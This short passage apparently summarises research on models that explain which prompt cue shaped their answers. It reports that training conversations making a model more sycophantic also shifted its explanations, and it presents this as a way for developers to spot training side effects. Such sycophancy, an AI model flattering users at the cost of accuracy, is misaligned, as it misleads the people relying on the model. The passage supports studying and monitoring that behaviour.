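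When the researchers mixed in training conversations that made the model more sycophantic, its explanations also shifted along with its answers, without any new labels. A developer could use this to notice side effects of training. However, each model learned about only one kind of cue, and the question always names that cue, so the model never has to identify which part of the prompt mattered.
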